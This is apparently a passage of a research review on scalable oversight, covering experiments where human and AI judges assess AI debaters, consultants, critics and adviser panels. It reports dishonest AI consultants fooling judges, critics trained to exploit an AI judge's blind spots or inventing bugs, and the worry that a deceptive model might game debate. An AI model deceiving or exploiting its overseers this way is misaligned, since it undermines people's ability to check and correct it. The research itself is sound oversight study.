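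In another round, the judges had a strong incentive to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure. Correct answers rose from 60.6% to 64.7% after the rebuttals, but almost as much without any arguments, from 63.3% to 66.7%. The extra time probably explains most of the improvement. None of the differences between judging with and without arguments was statistically significant.

### Debates between skilled people

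Michael and colleagues did not let the judge read the story, except for passages that the debaters quoted and the software marked as verbatim. The judge could question the debaters and decided when to end the debate. Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges, 12 of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team.

Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (*p* = .04). Michael and colleagues didn't test judges without help, but in 91% of debates the judge's first guess was between 45% and 55%, so unaided judges would have done little better than chance.

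Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies, and revealed less of the story (3.5% compared with 5.8%). Michael and colleagues think that judges needed less evidence in a debate because a claim is more believable when the opponent can't refute it. A consultant has no opponent, so the judge keeps asking for quotations. Dishonest consultants still fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that the judge got wrong, the judge never got the key evidence from the consultant.

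Judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies under a scoring rule that penalized each extra round. An immediate 50–50 answer scores −1, so judges in consultancies would have scored higher on average by giving that answer without talking to the consultant.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. Judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. GPT-4 rarely found useful new quotations, and it was unconvincing when it defended wrong answers. Judges were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%).

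The result for human debaters is encouraging but not very secure. Michael and colleagues started running debates in February 2023 but didn't add consultancies until June, and the participants changed in between. The *p*-value was also calculated as if the 250 sessions were independent, although they all drew on the same 19 people.

Some debates may have been too short. In a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong, they had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. However, Michael and colleagues classified only the mistakes, and judges may have stopped just as early in many debates that they got right.

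### AI debaters and more persuasive arguments

A few months later, Khan and colleagues found a clear benefit from AI debaters. Their debaters ran on GPT-4-Turbo and wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model chose the one most likely to persuade. After a training period, Khan and colleagues selected 21 of 30 people as judges. The judges made 953 judgments on 47 questions under several protocols.

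Judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. Readers who had the full story had scored 89% on a slightly broader set of questions, so debate closed most of the gap between them and unaided judges. The judges were well calibrated, if a little underconfident. They were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those.

Judges who could question the debaters between rounds were exactly as accurate as judges who only read a finished transcript.

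| Experiment | Judges | Who argued | Access to the story | No arguments | One advocate | Both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | 194 | Freelance writers | 90 seconds | 68% (73% with quotations) | Not tested | 72% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | 16 | Freelance writers | 5 minutes | 75% (with quotations) | Not tested | 72% |
| Michael and colleagues | 19 | Mostly student debaters | Quotations only | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
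| Khan and colleagues | 21 | GPT-4-Turbo | Quotations only | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also used AI judges to test whether more persuasive debaters make judges more or less accurate. They built 20 debaters of different strengths and rated each by how often it beat the others. Debaters did better when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive ones. When copies of the same debater then faced each other, the judges were more accurate with the stronger debaters.

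Making a consultant more persuasive made judges less accurate, the opposite of its effect in debate. Khan and colleagues think this is because the models' training had already made them good at defending right answers, so optimizing them further mostly helped them defend wrong ones. They caution that models trained this way tend to be honest, and that a deceptive model might behave differently in a debate.

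### Why the later results were positive

Quotations probably account for much of the later gains, but they can't explain the whole change, because Parrish and colleagues' judges had them too and could click on one to see it in context. When Khan and colleagues tested AI judges, accuracy fell if the debaters could argue but not quote. It was highest if they could quote but not argue, since any free text helped the dishonest debater. Parrish and colleagues' human judges also did slightly better with quotations alone. No human judge in the two later experiments saw quotations without arguments, so we can't tell how much of the rise from 60% to 88% came from the arguments.

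The number of rounds probably wasn't decisive either. Parrish and colleagues found that rebuttals made no difference to their judges. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges were no more accurate after debates of up to six rounds than after shorter ones, and weaker judges did worse as the rounds went on. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, AI judges were equally accurate after one turn and after two.

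Expecting another round may matter more than the round itself. Michael and colleagues point out that their debaters always had to expect a reply, which makes lying risky. Parrish and colleagues reused opening arguments from their first experiment, and the people who wrote them had not expected a reply. Those writers also earned a 50-cent bonus for each judge they persuaded of a wrong answer, but only 10 cents for each judge they persuaded of a right one.

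Access to the story is the most likely explanation. A judge who can search the text for "bounty" doesn't need an opponent to say that the story has no bounty hunters. For a judge without the text, the opponent's objection may be the only way to find out. The limited evidence on AI judges supports this explanation. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that debate reliably beat direct answering only where the judge lacked the text.

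The experiments also used different baselines. Parrish and colleagues compared judges who saw arguments for both sides with judges who saw no arguments. The later studies mainly compared two-sided argument with consultancy, which is probably easier to beat.

### How much depends on the lone advocate

A lone advocate is dangerous mainly because an unsure person can't tell a good argument for a false claim from a good argument for a true one. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people talked to a single AI system that argued for a true or a false claim. When they weren't confident initially, the system was equally persuasive whether the claim was true or false.

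But an AI system in ordinary use isn't wrong half the time. In Michael and colleagues' human consultancies, judges were right about 60% of the time with a dishonest consultant, which implies about 88% with an honest one. If the consultant were honest with probability *q*, the judge's accuracy would be

60% + 28% × *q*,

which reaches debate's 84% when *q* is about 0.86. A judge who simply accepted every answer from such a consultant would do slightly better still, at 86%. So debate is most useful when the AI system is often wrong or may be lying. With a system that is right 95% of the time, a debate that makes judges 84% accurate would be worse than no oversight, unless it caught errors that matter much more than the rest.

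In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested people with a consultant that was usually right. They recruited 192 people to answer difficult questions with help from GPT-3.5. The questions covered law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Each person answered four questions after chatting freely with the model. Half of the participants also saw its arguments for both possible answers.

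People who saw both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who only chatted. With roughly 380 answers in each group, the four-point difference could easily be due to chance. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so neither group improved on it. No opponent replied to the arguments these judges saw, and the debaters had no hidden text to quote, so the result is closer to Parrish and colleagues' than to the later ones. Recchia also studied free-form debate with Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

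Recchia and colleagues also reexamined an earlier experiment in which people working with a chatbot beat both the chatbot and people working alone. On factual questions, people did best when they asked the chatbot nothing, and they made more mistakes in longer conversations. People may have answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the chatbot when they didn't, which improves accuracy without anyone detecting an error. Hard questions could also have caused both the longer conversations and the mistakes.

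These debates always had two critics, split 1–1, so they provide little evidence about the best amount of disagreement. Parrish and colleagues came closest to testing the intensity of disagreement with human judges. They added rebuttals to two separate cases and found no effect. Their judges could read the story, so rebuttals might still matter to judges who can't.

The positive results also come from one kind of task, as Michael acknowledged in a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*. The judges had no reason to care which answer about a story was true, whereas the people in Carro and colleagues' experiments began with beliefs about the subject.

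### Critiques and invented flaws

A written critique is the least disagreement an AI critic can offer a judge, and it clearly helps people find flaws. In an experiment by Saunders and colleagues, readers found about 50% more flaws with a model's help and took hardly any longer over each answer. Most of the additional flaws were minor, though readers also found more serious ones.

Readers with critiques also rated the answers lower. This is an improvement only if the ratings given without critiques were too high, since a critic that always objects will lower the ratings of good answers too.

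When McAleese and colleagues tested their bug-finding critics on code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the critics' comments to human reviewers' comments 63% of the time. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had called "flawless." But they sometimes invented bugs. Human reviewers working with a critic found about as many bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer, so the reviewers must have rejected some of the false reports.

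Invented flaws mislead a judge more when real flaws are rare. Suppose a critic detects 80% of real bugs and reports a nonexistent bug in 15% of sound programs (both figures are made up). If 20 of 100 programs have a bug, the critic correctly flags 16 programs and wrongly flags 12, so 43% of its warnings are false. If the AI system improves until only 5 programs have a bug, the same critic correctly flags 4 and wrongly flags about 14, so 78% of its warnings are false, and a reviewer who trusts them all will mostly be changing code that works.

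False warnings do less harm if the judge can check them easily. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about debates on code and logic, says the main advantage of a critic is that it can direct the judge to one small part of a problem that is too large to check as a whole. A reviewer told that line 40 fails on an empty list can run the program with an empty list, but a reader told that a summary misses the point of a story may have to read the story.

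More recently, researchers have trained critics against AI judges. In their 2026 experiments on mathematical solutions, Kenton and colleagues found that critics could learn to exploit the judge's blind spots, which was easier than persuading it to adopt a correct solution. Limiting critics to 150 words prevented this, but it also left them less room to explain subtle errors, which a judge is least likely to find alone.

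## When the judge already holds a belief

Unlike the judges in the reading experiments, people who oversee AI systems will often already have an opinion. They may hold strong views on vaccines or the climate, or they may have seen the AI system's answer before checking it. Opposing arguments could correct a judge's mistaken belief, but they could also give the judge new reasons to keep it.

### How the same evidence can drive people apart

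*Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) describes the pessimistic possibility. Students who supported or opposed capital punishment read summaries of two invented studies, one finding that it deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. Both groups thought the study that agreed with them was better done, even though the researchers had swapped the studies' methods between participants. This is biased assimilation, or judging evidence by whether it fits what one already believes. Afterward, supporters said they had become more supportive and opponents said they had become more opposed, which is polarization.

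Biased assimilation doesn't always lead to polarization. Suppose a traveler is 90% sure that Alaska is the better destination and reads an argument for Bali that should count 3 to 1 against Alaska. By Bayes' rule, the traveler should then be 75% sure of Alaska. A biased traveler might count the argument as only 1.5 to 1 and end at 86%, which is too high but still a move toward Bali.

If the traveler also reads an equally strong argument for Alaska, the two arguments should cancel out and leave the traveler 90% sure of Alaska. A biased traveler who counts the argument for Alaska in full and the one for Bali at half strength ends up 95% sure. Someone who began 90% sure of Bali and has the opposite bias ends up 95% sure of Bali. A debate always gives the judge a case for each side, so it can polarize biased judges, which a single opposing argument can't do.

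Later researchers had more trouble finding polarization than biased assimilation. Lord and colleagues had asked students how much their views had changed. *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon* (Miller, McHoskey and colleagues, 1993) compared attitudes measured before and after, and the polarization that people reported mostly didn't show up. Guess and Coppock ran large survey experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and capital punishment (*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, 2020). People's views tended to move in the direction of the evidence they read, even when it contradicted what they believed.

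Opinions can still move apart when nobody moves away from the truth, if one side moves further than the other. According to a summary on Skeptical Science, a climate science website, Cook and Lewandowsky ran a 2016 experiment in which they told people about the scientific consensus on global warming. The message narrowed the gap between political camps in Australia and widened it in the United States, though it increased belief in human-caused warming overall.

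It also seems to matter whether people can tell which side a view comes from. Scientific American's *Harnessing the Power of "Collective Intelligence" to Change Beliefs about Global Warming* describes an experiment in which liberals and conservatives interpreted climate data in shared networks. Without political cues, both groups were more than 85% accurate by the third round, and the initial gap between them had closed. Both groups also improved when political cues were present, but the gap remained. AI debaters may benefit from belonging to no party, unless their arguments sound partisan.

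### Claims about COVID-19 and the climate

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested AI debate on subjects where people hold strong beliefs. For the COVID-19 experiment, the researchers screened 650 people and chose 34 who held mainstream scientific views and 34 skeptics. The claims came from a set of 121, one of which was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks.

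Judges first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. They then spent three rounds questioning either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, all of whom could cite scientific sources, and answered again. On COVID-19 claims, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and went from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy, so debate finished 10 points ahead. Across COVID-19 and climate claims, its lead ranged from 4 to 10 points.

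The last two columns below are calculated from the published percentages for COVID-19.

| Judges | Protocol | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% | 43% | 13% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% | 42% | 36% |
| Skeptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% | 46% | 17% |
| Skeptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% | 49% | 25% |

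Debate corrected wrong answers about as often as consultancy did, but judges who started out right were much less likely to change their minds with debate than with consultancy.

Debate raised accuracy by 6.9 points among mainstream judges and 7.0 among skeptics, while consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and skeptics more accurate. The abstract reports a larger improvement for mainstream judges (15.2 points) than for skeptics (4.7) because it compares final accuracy under debate with final accuracy under consultancy. The difference between the groups is uncertain, since the interaction between belief and protocol was not significant in a model that allowed for repeated answers from the same person (*p* = .13).

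Judges often changed their answers when an AI system contradicted them. When a lone consultant argued against a judge's first answer, the judge switched about 60% of the time, compared with 14% when the consultant agreed. Accepting bad arguments was a larger problem than stubbornness. Of the judges who started out right and heard a consultant argue for the wrong answer, only 49% were still right at the end.

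More confident judges were harder to correct. Debate corrected 62% of wrong answers from judges with low initial confidence, 50% with moderate confidence and 33% with high confidence. Biased assimilation could explain this, but a rational judge who is surer of an answer also needs stronger evidence to abandon it.

Judges' confidence was also more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Their Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the truth, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy (lower is better). Always answering "50%" scores 0.25, so the judges who saw a consultant would have scored better by doing that.

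This is good evidence that debate can correct specific mistakes, although all 896 sessions came from the same 68 people. It is weaker evidence about polarization. Mainstream and skeptical judges were almost equally accurate to begin with, because a general view of the pandemic doesn't settle a question about cloth masks. A skeptic could learn the right answer about masks and remain just as skeptical about vaccines.

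### Beliefs about unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues tied the general belief more closely to the question. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that many people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and planets outside the solar system. For each, they wrote a true general belief, a false one, and ten pairs of specific statements that followed from them. For example, someone who thinks nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft should doubt that the United States restricted an existing market for supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. About half of the judges began with the false general belief.

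The debaters, both running on Claude Opus 4.5, each made three statements of up to 100 words. Each judge saw only one debate or consultancy, so what they learned in one couldn't affect their answers in another. The experiment had 507 participants in five conditions. (The group sizes below are worked out from the percentages and add up to slightly less.)

| Condition | Judges | Right before | Right after debate or consultancy | Right after discussion |
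|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The gain in the first row is statistically significant (*p* = .028 after correction for multiple tests), and the small loss under consultancy is not. But the debate group started ten points below the consultancy group. The other groups all started between 50% and 52%, so the low start was probably bad luck, and a group that starts low by bad luck tends to improve anyway. If the 92 judges had ignored the debate and guessed, we would expect their accuracy to rise to 50%, and that rise would be slightly more than half of the actual gain. Their final accuracy of 57.6% is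 not significantly better than guessing (*p* is about .18).

A significant gain in one group and no gain in the other also doesn't show that the two protocols differ. That requires comparing final accuracies directly, and these were 57.6% for debate and 48.8% for consultancy. With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −6 to +24 points, so these two groups alone can't establish that debate beats consultancy.

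Combining groups gives a more reliable estimate of debate's effect. Judges in three conditions read a debate and answered the same question again before discussing it with anyone. The accuracy of these 324 judges rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, a gain of about 10 points instead of 16, and their final accuracy was clearly better than chance (*p* ≈ .002). It was also 10 points higher than the consultancy group's, but the interval for that difference includes zero (about −2 to +22).

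The related-subtopic condition tested whether correcting a judge's belief on one question also helps them answer a related one. A judge might read the debate about American policy in the 1970s and then say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Judges were right 58.4% of the time, about the same as those who answered the question the debaters had argued about, as we would expect if the debate had changed their general belief. But the evidence is weak, because 58.4% was not significantly above chance and the judges answered different questions before and after the debate.

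Among judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate, 74.0% were right, compared with 61.3% of all judges in this analysis. An overseer could accept the confident judgments and send the rest for further checking, but only 27.6% of judgments would meet a threshold of 85% confidence. Judges who had been less confident before the debate gained about 4 points more from it than the others, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

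The average gain is evidence that debate corrects judges, and Carro and colleagues report that it corrected far more wrong beliefs than it reversed correct ones. Hardening would be difficult to see in these figures because a judge who goes from 60% to 95% sure of a wrong answer counts as wrong both times.

### Voting and discussion among judges

Carro and colleagues also combined the judges' answers into group votes. A simple majority vote was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When the votes of more confident judges counted for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest final accuracy of any method they tried with people.

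Formal models of majority voting predict most of that extra gain. The judges whose answers went into the votes were individually right 47.5% of the time before the debates and 60.7% after. Majorities of three independent judges with those accuracies would be right 46% and 66% of the time. Voting can therefore turn a gain of 13 points into one of about 20 without any further change in the judges' beliefs.

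Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. Groups of two to four people talked for up to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, and their accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.2%. In the other condition, each person talked with two AI models assigned to opposite sides, in effect a second debate that the judge could join. Accuracy rose by about 3 points, which was not significant. The participants had all read the same debate already, so they may have had little new information to exchange.

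### AI judges told what to believe

AI judges did polarize clearly. Carro and colleagues gave AI models a true or false general belief in their instructions and asked them to answer from that perspective, but to revise it if they found strong enough reasons in the debate. The judgments were split evenly between models with the true belief and models with the false one. In the table, the figures for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with a true belief are calculated from the published averages.

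| AI judge | Protocol | Right, given a true belief | Right, given a false belief | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 91% → 93% | 13% → 8% | 78 points | 85 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 92% → 75% | 11% → 21% | 81 points | 54 points |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 86% → 99% | 17% → 6% | 70 points | 94 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Debate | 97% → 100% | 4% → 20% | 93 points | 80 points |

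With GPT-5.2, the two sides moved 24 points further apart, but average accuracy rose by only one point, from 51.5% to 52.5%. An experimenter who looked only at the average would conclude that the debates had almost no effect.

The results for Claude Sonnet 4 fit the biased traveler. A debate gives every judge an argument for the belief they started with, and judges on both sides moved further toward their own belief. In half of the consultancies, the judge heard only an argument against their starting belief, and the two sides moved closer together. But average accuracy fell slightly under both protocols, even though consultancy brought the judges closer together.

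Debate didn't polarize every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash became more accurate whether they held the true belief or the false one, though Gemini 3 Flash improved only slightly. The weaker open models usually became less accurate after a debate. In some setups, most of that loss came from models with the true belief, while those with the false belief hardly changed.

These results probably don't apply to people. Before the debate, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85% of the time with no assigned belief and 13% of the time when its instructions contained a false one. It probably knew most of the answers and gave wrong ones because its instructions called for them. A debate may then have helped it stay in character. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that part of the result may reflect conflicting instructions rather than a real change of belief.

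Another reason for doubt is that the AI judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* matched people too loosely to show whether those people would polarize. The researchers gave GPT-4o the age, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of each human judge. With these personas, it was right up to 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the people themselves. But it gave the same answer as the person it was imitating only 66.1% of the time. Two unrelated judges with those accuracies would agree about 61% of the time, and GPT-4o without a persona agreed with the person slightly more often, at 67.9%.

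Debate also had mixed effects on AI judges with no assigned belief. It raised GPT-5.2's score from 84.8% to 90.4%, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9% (*p* = .068) and that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the debaters are moderately more capable than the judge. A judge that is almost as capable may have little to learn, and a much weaker one may not be able to evaluate the arguments. The benefit would then rise and later fall as the capability gap grows. This gap is separate from how much the debaters disagree. However, they didn't vary the gap directly, and human judges benefited even though their gap was presumably the largest.

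### When AI judges talk to each other

Carro and colleagues then let panels of three or seven AI judges discuss each debate. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, reading the debate had raised accuracy from 91.2% to 97.1% among judges with a true belief and lowered it from 10.9% to 3.9% among judges with a false belief. Discussion then lowered the first group's accuracy to 84.7% and raised the second's to 15.3%. This narrowed the gap between the two groups by 24 points, but average accuracy fell slightly, from about 51% to 50%.

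The judges mostly conformed to the majority. A judge in the minority changed its answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach consensus, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. Requiring consensus also made panels significantly less accurate. The loss came from panels in which most judges had been given the true belief, where accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%, so a single mistaken judge sometimes persuaded two correct ones to abandon the right answer.

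In the panels of three copies, minority judges with the true belief abandoned the right answer 25.8% of the time, while those with the false belief adopted it 17.7% of the time. Had the two rates been equal, conformity would have done no harm on balance. Carro and colleagues think false positions may have been more persuasive here, or the model may have held the false belief more firmly.

The pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models with different personas. When these panels had seven judges, a correct minority gave in 11.1% of the time and a mistaken minority 27.8% of the time. Discussion raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Because the mixed panels varied both the models and the personas, the experiment can't show which of them helped. Adding judges didn't make any kind of panel significantly more accurate.

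### Believing in the AI system itself

A judge with no opinion about the subject may still have found the AI adviser reliable in the past, and so expect its next answer to be right. Recchia and colleagues connect this expectation to automation bias and confirmation bias. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the broader tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes, and includes biased assimilation.

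For their main experiment, they recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, on the same difficult subjects as in their earlier experiment. Participants saw an answer written by GPT-4 and could then check it online. Half also received questions from GPT-4 meant to guide their research.

In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing the research, even when those answers were wrong. Effective checking should have lowered their confidence in the wrong answers, even though it was reasonable to start out fairly confident in a system that is usually right. The research questions gave no overall advantage.

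This is evidence that beliefs can harden without an opponent. GPT-4 guided people in investigating its answer, but no critic defended the alternative, so the experiment doesn't show how these judges would have responded to a debate. It does suggest that an overseer should hear the arguments before learning which answer the AI system favors. Recchia and colleagues describe the ideal judge as someone with no prior leaning who doesn't know which side the system favors.

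Most debate experiments meet the second condition automatically, because the protocol assigns the sides. In practice, a person will often see an AI system's recommendation first and ask for objections afterward. Asking people whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result may help in that situation. In Lord, Lepper and Preston's *Considering the Opposite* (1984), this question reduced biased assimilation much more than telling people to be fair and unbiased, which had little effect.

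### Telling correction from polarization

Some experiments measure whether people changed their opinions but can't show whether the change corrected a mistake. In *This House Debates AI*, Llama 3.1 405B took part in 100 formal debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Five people rated each debate, and their opinions tended to shift toward the side they thought had won, whether that side was the model or a person. A good argument may have persuaded them, but they may also have been more willing to award the win to a side they already liked, in which case debates could push people with opposite views further apart. The average shift doesn't show which happened, and such debate motions often have no right answer to check it against.

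The questions put to human judges about COVID-19, climate and unfamiliar science have right answers, and the judges seem to have moved toward them, by roughly 7 to 10 points where the before-and-after figures are clearest. Among the AI judges, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 polarized when given a belief, while Gemini 2.5 Pro moved toward the right answer. None of the experiments with people shows that AI debate polarizes them, but none was well designed to detect polarization.

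A better test would measure how strongly people hold a general belief, such as that vaccines are safe, before and after they read the same debates about specific claims. It would also include a comparable group that reads no debates, since opinions drift between surveys, and would report the change separately for each side.

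## What happens when a panel of AI advisers splits

Unlike most debaters, advisers on a panel disagree sincerely, so the way they split is itself evidence. Tsuchiya and Baba provide the most direct evidence on how much of this disagreement a judge can use, because they showed the same judges unanimous panels, panels with one dissenter and almost evenly divided panels.

### Panels of one, three and five

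The main study included 260 of the 348 participants, all recruited on a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Tsuchiya and Baba gave each person one of three prediction tasks and a panel of one, three or five advisers, so each of the nine groups had 26 to 32 people. The tasks were to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and whether a speed dater would want to see a partner again.

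Each participant judged 50 cases. For each case, they gave an answer and a confidence rating from 0 to 6, read the advisers' answers one at a time, and then answered and rated their confidence again. Every adviser was right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases. GPT-4o wrote a short explanation for each adviser's answer, based on the three facts that had influenced the adviser most. Participants had to pick out those facts before going on, so someone with five advisers worked through 250 explanations.

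People were right 64% of the time on average before any advice. On the income task, those with three advisers finished at 73.7%, compared with 70.6% for those with one (*p* = .012). On the dating task, the medians were 68% with three advisers and 64% with one (*p* = .002). Panel size made no significant difference on the reoffending task. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task, though the difference on the dating task was close to significant (*p* = .064).

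Tsuchiya and Baba suggest an optimal panel size, but their results fit a plateau just as well. An inverted U requires a fall from three advisers to five, and they report no significant fall. We would expect a plateau if the advisers shared some of their mistakes. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, as in the earlier example, the majority of three advisers would be right 73.2% of the time and the majority of five 74.4%. Going from one adviser to three would add 3.2 points, and from three to five only 1.2, which is far too little to detect with about 30 people per group.

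The splits made a clearer difference. After a 4–1 split, judges became significantly more accurate on all three tasks. After a 3–2 split, they didn't improve significantly on any of them. Their confidence rose after a unanimous panel, hardly changed after a 4–1 split and fell after a 3–2 split, from 3.79 to 3.17 on income and from 3.54 to 3.13 on reoffending. (The small fall on dating was not significant.)

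Tsuchiya and Baba suggest that a nearly even split among five advisers confuses people by overloading them with conflicting opinions. If they are right, too much disagreement can stop a judge from using good advice. But a 3–2 majority is also right less often than a larger one, so the judges may simply have had less to learn from it.

### Switching to right advice and holding out against wrong advice

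A judge relies on advice appropriately by following it when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Tsuchiya and Baba measured the two separately, using only the cases in which the judge's first answer differed from the majority's:

switching = (times the judge switched to a right majority) / (times the majority was right and the judge was wrong)

holding out = (times the judge kept a right answer) / (times the judge was right and the majority was wrong)

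Suppose a judge disagrees with the majority on 20 cases, and the majority is right on 12 of them. If the judge switches on 9 of those 12, the switching score is 75%. If the judge keeps the right answer on 2 of the other 8, the holding-out score is 25%. The judge is then right on 11 of the 20 cases, one fewer than if they had always followed the majority.

With five advisers, the averages were as follows. The last column also covers only the cases that began with a disagreement.

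| Task | Split | Switched to right advice | Held out against wrong advice | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 5–0 | 99% | 20% | 56% |
| Income | 4–1 | 80% | 51% | 75% |
| Income | 3–2 | 31% | 68% | 56% |
| Reoffending | 5–0 | 68% | 58% | 67% |
| Reoffending | 4–1 | 35% | 50% | 37% |
| Reoffending | 3–2 | 22% | 84% | 45% |
| Dating | 5–0 | 63% | 44% | 62% |
| Dating | 4–1 | 43% | 62% | 49% |
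| Dating | 3–2 | 24% | 67% | 38% |

On the income task, one dissenter made judges 19 points less likely to switch to the majority's answer when it was right, and 31 points more likely to hold out when it was wrong. A dissenter therefore helps the judge if the majority is right in fewer than 62% of its disagreements with the judge (31/(31 + 19)), and hurts if the majority is right more often. On the dating task, the break-even point is about 47%. On the reoffending task, judges did worse on both measures when one adviser dissented.

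On the income task, judges who had disagreed with the majority were most accurate after a 4–1 split, though the differences between splits were not significant. On the other two tasks, they were most accurate after a unanimous panel.

The holding-out scores are noisy because judges didn't often face a unanimous panel that was wrong. Tsuchiya and Baba describe the unanimous panels as "highly accurate." None of the changes in holding out between 5–0 and 4–1 panels was significant.

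Panels of three show the trade-off more clearly. When one of the three advisers dissented, holding out rose from 21% to 60% on income, 42% to 75% on reoffending and 32% to 65% on dating. Switching fell from 90% to 46% on income, 54% to 31% on reoffending and 59% to 37% on dating. All six changes were significant. Judges who had disagreed with the majority ended up right 6 to 9 percentage points less often when an adviser dissented.

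A dissenter seems to make judges more reluctant to change their answers, without making them better at telling good advice from bad. As in Asch's experiments, a single dissenter weakened the majority's influence, but here the majority was usually right.

Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the strong influence of unanimous panels partly to pressure to conform. Liel and Zalmanson (2025), in *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, also propose that people sometimes adopt an algorithm's advice because of normative pressure. This pressure comes from the legitimacy algorithms have in a workplace or society, and it is different from trusting the algorithm or wanting to save effort.

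However, Tsuchiya and Baba's participants reported little pressure. Their ratings averaged between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, whatever the size of the panel. In a second study, another 88 people had three advisers made to seem human, with names, faces and a conversational style. They were no more accurate and no more reliant on the advice than people with three plain advisers. A unanimous panel may influence people mostly because they correctly think it is probably right.

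### Were the judges overloaded?

The lack of improvement after 3–2 splits doesn't require any confusion. If a judge who disagrees with the majority is equally likely to switch whether the majority is right or wrong, then

gain in accuracy = switching rate × (majority's accuracy − judge's accuracy).

After a 3–2 split on the income task, judges switched to the majority's answer in 30% of the cases where they disagreed with it. In the five-adviser calculation, that majority is right 70% of the time if the advisers' errors are independent and 57% if the errors have a correlation of 0.3. A judge who is right 64% of the time alone and switches in 30% of disagreements would gain about 2 points in the first case and lose about 2 in the second. After a 4–1 split, where judges switched in 74% of disagreements, the gain would be 21 points with independent errors and 6 with correlated ones. Real judges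 are probably less accurate on cases that divide the advisers, but by this calculation even a clear-headed judge might have gained almost nothing from a 3–2 panel.

The confusion ratings don't support the overload explanation either. Tsuchiya and Baba asked participants whether the AI support had been confusing. Average answers on the 0–6 scale were almost identical on the income task (2.40 with one adviser, 2.41 with three and 2.43 with five) and did not differ significantly by panel size on the other tasks. But participants answered only once, after 50 cases, so the question could have missed confusion that arose only in the 3–2 cases.

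The drop in confidence is hard to interpret. Confidence also fell on all three tasks after advisers split 2–1, but judges became more accurate after those splits. A divided panel is a good reason to think a case is hard, and Sasahara and colleagues point out that trusting a narrow majority less can be correct.

The best evidence for overload comes from comparing 2–1 splits with 3–2 splits. Both have a one-vote majority, which is right 70% of the time if the advisers are independent. If their correlation is 0.3, the majority is right 61% of the time in a 2–1 split and 57% in a 3–2 split. Yet judges improved significantly after 2–1 splits on every task and after 3–2 splits on none. They also switched to correct advice less often after 3–2 splits than after 2–1 splits (31% vs. 46% on income, 22% vs. 31% on reoffending, and 24% vs. 37% on dating). The main difference was that 3–2 splits gave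 judges five explanations to read instead of three.

This comparison has weaknesses too. Different people saw the two kinds of panel, and Tsuchiya and Baba didn't test the difference between them directly. A 2–1 split is also more common than a 3–2 split (63% of cases compared with 44%, if the advisers are independent), which makes an improvement easier to detect.

The averages in the table give one more clue. If the majority is right in a fraction *w* of the disagreements, then

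right in the end = *w* × switching + (1 − *w*) × holding out.

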